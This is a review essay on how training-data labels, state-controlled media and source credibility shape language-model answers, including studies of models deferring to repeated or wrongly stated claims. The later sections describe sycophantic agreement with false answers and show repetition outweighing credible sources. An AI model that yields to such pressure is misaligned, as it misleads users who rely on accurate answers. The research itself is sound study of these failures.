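In May 2025, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi tested whether labelling documents with quality scores, topics or full web addresses helps pretraining (*URLs Help, Topics Guide*). They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, with labels on 90% of the text and unlabelled text spread throughout training. With full web addresses, a model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on all 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels brought no clear benefit, and adding a quality score to the address cancelled the address's advantage.

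In November 2025, two of the same researchers and their colleagues reached a different conclusion about quality scores. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) found that more precise scores saved as much training text as web addresses did. The earlier labels had only three possible values, because FineWeb-Edu contains only documents that score about 3 or higher and the scores were rounded to whole numbers. The new labels used the unrounded scores, written as two-digit numbers from 25 to 50.

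| Label before each document | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |

The two studies therefore agree on the coarse scores and disagree mostly about how much detail a label needs. The differences are small, though, and the last two rows are averages of three training runs, while the others come from single runs. The scores are FineWeb-Edu's ratings of educational value, so even a clear benefit wouldn't show that the model had learned which documents were true.

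*Beyond URLs* also tested the parts of a web address separately. The domain name, which identifies the source, raised the average to 47.2%, about half the benefit of the full address. The part after the domain name, which often summarises the page, raised it to 46.9% on its own. Some of the benefit of a web address therefore comes from information about the document's topic rather than its source.

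The label's position also mattered. When the researchers moved the address to the end of the document, where the model had to predict it, the average was 46.8%, almost the same as with no label. The tags and newspaper names in the fine-tuning experiments also lost much of their effect when placed at the end of a text.

A model can pick up some of this information without a real label. In another run, the researchers put the same five meaningless tokens before most of the documents. The average rose to 47.1%, and the model's attention to those tokens differed between documents of low, medium and high quality. The model had apparently learned to recognise some aspects of quality from the text alone, though again "quality" need not include accuracy.

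The most relevant finding for neutral prompts is that, in the May study, web addresses helped only when the prompt contained five worked examples before the question. With the question alone, the labelled model averaged 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. The researchers suggest that a model needs a longer prompt to infer what kind of text it is reading. They also could not reproduce the benefit that Gao and colleagues found with a cooldown, perhaps because they used different text and different tests.

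Labels are now used outside experiments too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the developers of this open model put a description of each document's type, language, subject and source before its text to speed up learning.

### Weights and labels on a disputed claim

None of the labelling experiments gave two sources conflicting claims about the same fact. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-3's source weights would raise the probability of the correct answer about knuckle-cracking to 46%, but by the mixture formula, adding only web addresses would leave it at 10%, even for a perfect predictor.

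A real model could depart from that 10%. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored far more from text with a marker than from the same text without one, after the same number of readings, so a labelled source can have more influence than its share of the text suggests. But the source that gained in their experiment was the one that repeated its facts, and on knuckle-cracking that source could just as well be the forum.

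## State-controlled media in the training data of commercial models

Developers can reweight and label their training text, but other people write most of it, and some publishers can fill the web with their own version of events far more easily than others. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how governments that control the press affect what models say in *State media control influences large language models*. Five of their six studies concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print.

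The researchers used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping.

In the knuckle-cracking example, the myth appears more often, but the correction is written in a more authoritative style. State-coordinated news has both advantages, and neither depends on accuracy. Dozens of newspapers may print the same script on the same day, in the formal prose that Li and colleagues' models favored over informal writing. Because the articles agree with one another, a model could also learn to treat them as reliable.

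State-coordinated news can be true, however. One of the scripted articles reports that China's central bank cut interest rates in May 2015, which it did. Waight and colleagues did not measure how accurate the articles were, so their studies can show that a controlled press influences models, but not that models repeat its errors.

### Matches in a public web collection

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text with about 189 million Chinese documents. They counted a document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. To set the threshold, they had two assistants read pairs of documents. One assistant judged that 86% of the pairs just above the threshold showed signs that one document had copied the other or that both had copied a common source. The other assistant judged that 95% did.

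About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the same rate. The higher rates among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% depending on the search term, are more relevant to frequency matching.

Waight and colleagues found about 41 times as many documents sharing wording with state media as documents hosted at a Chinese Wikipedia address. The Wikipedia count leaves out text copied to other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12.

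Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared passages with an official article but did not reprint all of it. This may be why so much repetition remained in CulturaX even after deduplication.

A model that had learned to discount text from state newspapers' web addresses would therefore fail to recognise most of this material, unless the wording revealed its source. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart says that language models "separate the message from the messenger", but on many of these pages the text had already been separated from its state source before any model was trained on it.

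The match count leaves out the effects of censorship, which also changes claim frequency. If a censor deleted five of the ten reference entries on knuckle-cracking, the myth's share would rise from 90% to 95% without anyone repeating it again.

### Phrases that commercial models can finish

The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so the second study looked for signs of memorisation. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether its continuation nearly matched the rest.

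Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The state phrases were no easier to guess. In a sample of CulturaX, 6% of their openings had only one possible ending, compared with 44% for the ordinary phrases. Many of the ordinary phrases seem to have been boilerplate, such as a website's notice that an article represents only its author's views.

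The team also tried three-sentence passages, chosen at random from 6,499 scripted articles that at least thirty newspapers had printed on a single day. At least one model could finish 37 of the passages, including one from the report on interest rates. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on the articles or copies of them. But a model can reproduce a slogan about Xi Jinping's thought without asserting it in answer to a question.

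### The same amount of text from three sources

The third study tested cause and effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model that had read very little Chinese. This is the experiment presented in *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. Waight and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on three kinds of Chinese text:

- scripted news
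- unscripted news from the same group of 46 newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length
- general web pages of similar length, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media.

They then used the same English examples to teach these copies and an unaltered one to answer questions, and asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each altered copy's replies with the unaltered copy's and chose the reply in each pair that was more favourable to China. If there were no difference, it would choose the altered copy's reply 50% of the time.

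After 6,400 training examples, the copy trained on scripted news gave the more favourable reply almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made replies more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect, followed by unscripted news and then general web text. The table shows how the copies answered one question after 64,000 examples.

| Further training | Reply to "Is China an autocracy?" |
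|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democracy |

Individual replies don't always follow this order. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the copy trained on unscripted news mentioned problems, while the copy trained on general web text praised the elections and described a multi-party system.

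The three copies were trained on the same number of examples, so the volume of text can't explain the differences between them. The scripted and unscripted news came from the same newspapers, so the newspapers' names and general style probably can't explain why the scripted news had more effect. The most likely explanations are what the articles claimed and how often they repeated it.

Training the two copies on equal volumes of scripted and unscripted news doesn't ensure that claims appear equally often in both. The 6,499 widely printed articles came from the scripted set and fell into 1,788 clusters, an average of nearly four articles per cluster, so the scripted training data probably repeated the same claims more often. The topics used for matching were also as broad as "local politics", so the scripted articles may have contained more about national leaders.

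The experiment didn't vary frequency and source cues separately. To do so, the researchers could have used each script once in one condition and several times in another, and rewritten the same scripts as forum posts.

One of the journal's referees objected that commercial models are trained on state media alongside neutral and critical text, while this model was given a nearly uniform set. The authors replied that state-coordinated text makes up a large part of CulturaX's text on sensitive political subjects. They added that the news wasn't the last text the model was trained on, because its training to answer questions came afterward. But they agree that text used later in training probably has more influence than earlier text, as in the other experiments that added text to existing models, and they present the result only as a plausible mechanism.

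The result held when the experiment was repeated with Llama 3.1, but weakened when the question-answering examples were translated into Chinese. The effect of state media on an assistant therefore depends partly on the language of its post-training, which complicates any comparison of a commercial model's answers in two languages.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the nine research assistants comparing them couldn't tell which answer was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time.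 For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce.

A larger comparison used language models as judges and covered four commercial models.

| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that people had actually asked, 822 of them to ChatGPT and 130 on two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

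A model that strictly matched claim frequency would give the same answer in either language, unless it counted claims in each language separately. Source imitation explains the gap between languages more easily, because the language of a question is a cue to the source. The gap was wider in each company's larger model, as expected if larger models imitate more precisely, although these models differ in more than size.

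State media may not explain the whole gap. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China for other reasons, and the general web text in the Llama experiment also moved answers in that direction. Post-training could also contribute. If a developer rewards balanced political answers mainly in English, the English answers will change more than the Chinese ones.

A more favourable answer is also not necessarily false. Some questions asked for the model's view of a leader, or whether that leader was "great", which a reference work can't settle. Others, such as whether China is a democracy, depend partly on definitions. The judges chose which of two answers was more positive, so a small difference in tone counted as much as a reversal. They didn't check either answer against the facts, and the English one could also be wrong.

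### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so its own press probably supplies much of the text in that language. The team asked four commercial models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, once in the national language and once in English. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

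In countries with less press freedom, the answer in the national language was more often more favourable than the English one. In countries with the most press freedom, the two answers were about equally favourable or the English one was more favourable. The pattern was weaker for questions about leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tended to avoid judging politicians.

This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Models were probably trained on little text in the languages of some of the least free countries, such as Turkmenistan and Tajikistan, and that alone might make answers in those languages blander or more positive. To check for this, Waight and colleagues asked models about the United States and China in the same languages. Answers about these two countries generally didn't show the pattern, which counts against a general tendency to be positive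 in certain languages. The original correlation also held when they compared the national language with Spanish instead of English.

These checks don't identify which feature of a controlled press is responsible. Such a press repeats official claims, and censorship removes critical ones. Frightened or patriotic citizens may also write favourably about their government without being told to. All of this changes how often each claim appears in a language, but it doesn't show whether a model gives extra weight to a claim because a newspaper made it.

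In a smaller study in the paper's supplement, Waight and colleagues avoided the problem of tone by asking for a number. They collected the childhood vaccination schedules of 59 countries and asked three models, in each country's main language, at what age a child should receive a given dose. When the local schedule for a dose differed from the American one, the models still gave the American age between 51% and 69% of the time.

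The local age was more likely to appear when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. GPT-4o gave it about 8% of the time for countries with 60% of a language's speakers, and about 17% for countries with 98%. Health authorities issue both schedules, so reliability is unlikely to explain the preference for the American one. Its frequency on the web might, but nobody counted how often each schedule appeared in the training text. The questions also didn't name a country, so the American age wasn't strictly wrong.

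### Newer models

The audits in the paper used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author, has since described a replication on current models in which the main findings held. Every model in the replication still gave answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and newer models tended to be more positive in Chinese than older ones. Across 38 countries, press freedom had a correlation of −0.89 with how much more favourable a model was in the national language.

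The newer models also completed far more of the test phrases. *Memorization Evidence*, the replication's page on this test, notes that this increase is consistent with earlier research on larger models. Completion rates also rose for ordinary web phrases, so the increase doesn't show that developers now train on a larger share of state media.

The replication also ranked nine current models by how favourable their answers were to China. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, gave the most favourable answers in both languages, and Messing found phrases typical of state media in its English answers. Comparing answers between languages would understate this kind of influence, because it affects the English answers too. A developer could therefore close the gap between languages, for example by translating every question into English before the model answers, without removing state media's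 influence.

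## What finished models do when the prompt names conflicting sources

Many assistants search the web before they answer, so conflicting claims often reach them in the prompt. Suppose a user pastes in nine forum posts and one reference entry that disagree about knuckle-cracking. The model can compare all ten and see where each came from, whereas in pretraining it would usually have read them separately. If its answer follows the reference entry, it has learned something about sources, but it may still have learned from the forum posts in pretraining without discounting them.

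A writer who quotes both an official register and an anonymous account usually believes the register, so a model could learn to side with registers just by predicting what such writers say next. Tests with prompts are therefore only indirect evidence of how training weighs claims, but they let researchers pit repetition directly against credibility.

### Which sources models favour

Early work omitted the sources' names. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web pages that disagree on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave five models, including GPT-4, a passage supporting "yes" and a passage supporting "no" without their web addresses, then recorded which passage each answer matched.

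Relevance had the largest effect. Models agreed with a passage substantially more often when researchers added a line at the top saying that it was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or made the passage less convincing, so the preference for formal styles that models showed when trained on conflicting biographies may not carry over to text in a prompt. The comparison is imperfect, because editing a web page is a smaller change than turning a newspaper profile into a novel.

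Schuster and colleagues tested how the type of source affects a model's choice between conflicting claims. They used 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities, so no model could know the answers from training. Each prompt contained two tables about the same entity, identical except for one detail. For example, one table might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987. A heading attributed each table to an invented government office, newspaper, private person or social media user. Thirteen open-weight assistants, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, chose between the two answers.

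The researchers measured how many percentage points naming the sources added to the probability of an answer, compared with showing the same tables without sources. They tested all 7,440 conflicts with the tables in both orders, since many models favour a table because of its position.

All thirteen models preferred a table with any kind of source to one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked government offices and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and the overall ranking put government first. The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. The circulation preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figures as article numbers, so the size of the numbers alone did not explain it.

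These sources were invented, so they had no record of accuracy. The models could respond only to their type and apparent popularity, which means the experiment measures presumed credibility rather than reliability.

### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues then supported the government office's answer with one table and the social media answer in three ways. The results table shows how much each kind of support changed the models' preference on average.

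| Support for the social media answer | Change in preference | Answer the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table with two users named in its heading | 6.2 points | Government |

All thirteen models switched to the social media answer when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. The amount of text affected their answers much more than the number of people behind it, whereas a careful reader would give weight to a second user but not to a second copy from the same one.

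The effect is also larger than counting would produce. If a model gave each table equal weight, a second copy would double the odds of the repeated answer. Doubling the odds raises a probability by at most about 17 percentage points, but the measured change was 30.

The models usually favored repeated tables without a source over a single table with a named source. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a source, so naming a source reduces the effect somewhat. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but only the largest Llama model then kept its original ranking.

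The original preferences were sometimes weak, which made them easy to reverse. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, favoured government offices over social media users by only 3.4 points, and repetition shifted its preference by 33.2 points. The researchers also tested only two copies against one, so the results don't show how many copies it would take to reverse a much stronger preference.

To reduce the effect of repetition, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on prompts with and without a repeated table, training it to match the probabilities the original model gave without repetition. The training examples contrasted newspapers with private individuals, while the test used government offices and social media users to check whether the training generalized to other kinds of sources. The test prompt also included an instruction to consider credibility.

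| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 to 9.55 points | 29.6 to 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 to 7.2 points | 3.4 to 9.1 points |

When a government source conflicted with information that had no source, fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government. When the government source conflicted with social media, the effect fell by 78.3% and the preference for government grew. These are averages over seven training runs, but the team fine-tuned only this one small model and tested it only on tables.

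The result shows that a model can learn to discount copies when training rewards this. Ordinary next-word prediction may instead reward giving copies more weight, because a claim that has already appeared twice in a document is likely to appear again.

### Recognising a good source and using it

A model can repeat a claim from a bad source because it rates the source wrongly, or because it rates the source correctly but doesn't apply the rating. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) often found the second failure in *The SMeL Test*. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica and the *New York Times* to 4chan and fan fiction. Each document was labeled with a matching web address or "unknown", and the prompt told the model being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources.

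In the first of three tasks, the only document on the subject was unreliable, and the model should have declined to answer. In the second, two documents contradicted each other, and the model should have given the reliable one's answer. In the third, the model had to summarise two documents and should have left out the unreliable one's material. The table gives the range of error rates across sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

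| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to use a lone unreliable document | 99–100% | 37–71% | 99–100% |
| Choose between contradictory documents | 10–34% | 3–29% | 1–28% |
| Summarise without the unreliable material | 20–79% | 5–67% | 41–87% |

When two documents contradicted each other, o3 usually chose the more reliable one, but it almost always repeated an unreliable document when nothing contradicted it. The worst results for summaries involved Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman class as potentially trustworthy, so it is debatable whether some of those were errors.

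All the models could say which sources were better when asked separately. In another version of the test, the researchers inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, into real news articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the reliable article's answer 24% of the time, mostly because it replied that it didn't know. In one such reply, it said the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still didn't give that article's answer.

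Reasoning models did much better than others at resolving contradictions, apparently because they could write down a judgment of each source and then use it. The repetition results came from models that had to answer immediately with a single letter, so they may overstate how easily a reasoning model would switch. Even so, Gemini sometimes noted in its reasoning that a document was fan fiction but still included the document's claims in the summary.

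Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured the two failures separately. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. They then told each model that a real news site had given a certain figure, and asked again. They used 132 sites that varied in reliability and popularity, and the figure was either the true value or a third, half, two times or three times that value.

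The models hardly took reliability into account. In comparisons of two sites giving the same figure for the same question, they revised their answer more for the more reliable site only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Across all trials, the size of the revision correlated at 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at distinguishing between sites.

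In another version, the models rated each site's reliability before revising their answer. Two correlations separate the failures:

- The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a combined score from several expert ratings, so they judged the sites moderately well.
- The size of their revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they made only partial use of those judgments.

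The second correlation probably understates how much the models used their ratings. Even a model that relied on its ratings completely would change its answer only slightly if the new figure was close to its first answer, so a correlation of 1 is not realistic. But in this version, the revisions still had a correlation of only 0.089 with the sites' actual reliability.

Models do better when they only have to identify unreliable sources. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models agreed with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on 85% to 97% of the sites it considers unreliable. The models also tended to misclassify right-leaning sites as unreliable and centrist or left-leaning ones as reliable, so political leaning probably influenced their judgments.

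Asking a model about its sources can also give a misleading picture of its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of comparison. In 139 of 195 cases, the model stated the same preference it had shown when choosing between tables, but more strongly. In 38 cases, it stated the opposite preference.

Knowing which sources are reliable is therefore not enough for truthful-source inference, even when the relevant text is in front of the model.

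### Stated accuracy and a visible record

A prompt can also state how reliable a source is, so the model does not have to estimate it. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then repeated each question, adding that some source had chosen a particular wrong option. The percentages below are the shares of initially correct answers that switched to that option.

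| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | Source "correct 50% of the time" | Source "correct 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the stated accuracy, and Claude responded mainly to the highest figure. GPT-5.4 rarely switched and Qwen switched about a quarter of the time, and the stated accuracy had little effect on either.

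A low rate is not necessarily better. Without the added sentence, the models answered only about half of the questions correctly, so following a source that really was right 90% of the time would usually have improved their answers. The test counts only cases where the source was wrong, so it can show whether a model responds to stated reliability but not whether it responds by the right amount.

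In the same study, the models switched 41.1% of the time when a "subject expert" had chosen the wrong option and 12.5% of the time when "most people" had. This need not conflict with the finding that repetition beats a government source, because a sentence reporting that many people agree does not repeat their claim. Naming two users above one table also had little effect. In prompts, at least, reading a claim again seems to influence models more than reading that it is popular.

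A visible track record is closer to the evidence from which a model might learn reliability in training. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used an invented village where two people, Oren and Teo, forecast the river level every week. The prompt listed 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes, with one forecaster right 18 times and the other 10. It then gave a claim that one of them supported, and the model rated the claim's truth from 0 to 100. Some claims gave a natural cause for a local event, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, while others blamed the same event on spirits.

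The table shows how many points higher the rating was when the better forecaster supported the claim. The middle column covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen.

| Kind of claim | Five models | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| New river forecast | 19–41 points | 16 points |
| Natural cause of an event | 18–30 points | 3 points |
| Spiritual cause of an event | 0–6 points | 0 points |

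All six models used the record to judge new forecasts. Five also used it to judge claims about a different subject, natural causes, but it had almost no effect on how they judged spiritual claims. Llama could recall the record but applied it almost only to forecasts.

Part of the gap could arise because the models rated spiritual claims as nearly impossible from the start, so an endorsement could raise the ratings only slightly. To check this, Guan told the models that they were lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist. Spiritual claims then started at 26 to 63 points. The gap remained in four of the five models that had applied the record to natural causes and disappeared in the fifth, Qwen.

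Limiting a source's record to its subject can be sensible, since accurate river forecasts are poor evidence of knowledge about ghosts. Khan et al. found a similar pattern with academic journals. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when it was attached to health papers, but 19% when it was attached to computer vision papers. Likewise, a reference work's good record on geography might do little to make models accept its medical claims.

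### Pretraining or assistant training

Schuster and colleagues believe that models absorb human judgments of credibility from their training data. This is plausible, but they tested only models already trained as assistants, so their experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

Khan et al. provide evidence for both. They presented models with the same news story, research paper or product under different source names. When models had strong preferences, they ranked the sources similarly even if the models came from different companies, which Khan et al. attribute to shared web text. But Meta's own Llama assistant had markedly different preferences from an assistant built on the same Llama model and trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The two had the same pretraining, so later training must have caused the difference.

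In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, models that chose exactly one of the two typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were swapped, the figure was 2%.

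Song and colleagues then trained models with direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. If the better answer came more often from a particular site, the models learned to prefer that site. Balancing the pairs reduced an existing preference. A developer who rewards only good answers can therefore accidentally teach a model to prefer one source over another, because the model can use the site's name as a shortcut for quality. The random tags in fine-tuning had a similar effect, but here the training signal was a choice between answers.

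Part of the behaviour seems to start before post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions where the prompt states a wrong answer as fact. The attention heads that carry the stated answer into the model's reply were already active in the base version. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early heads of this kind, but hardly changed the heads that retrieve the model's own answer.

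So pretraining seems to teach a model to follow claims in its prompt, and post-training can strengthen this tendency. But the stated answers had no named source, so the comparison doesn't show when a model learns to prefer one source over another. Guan suggests that pretraining text and assistant training could both contribute to the gap between natural and spiritual claims, and expects any contribution from assistant training to be weaker in base models. None of these studies gave base and assistant versions of the same model conflicting claims from named sources.
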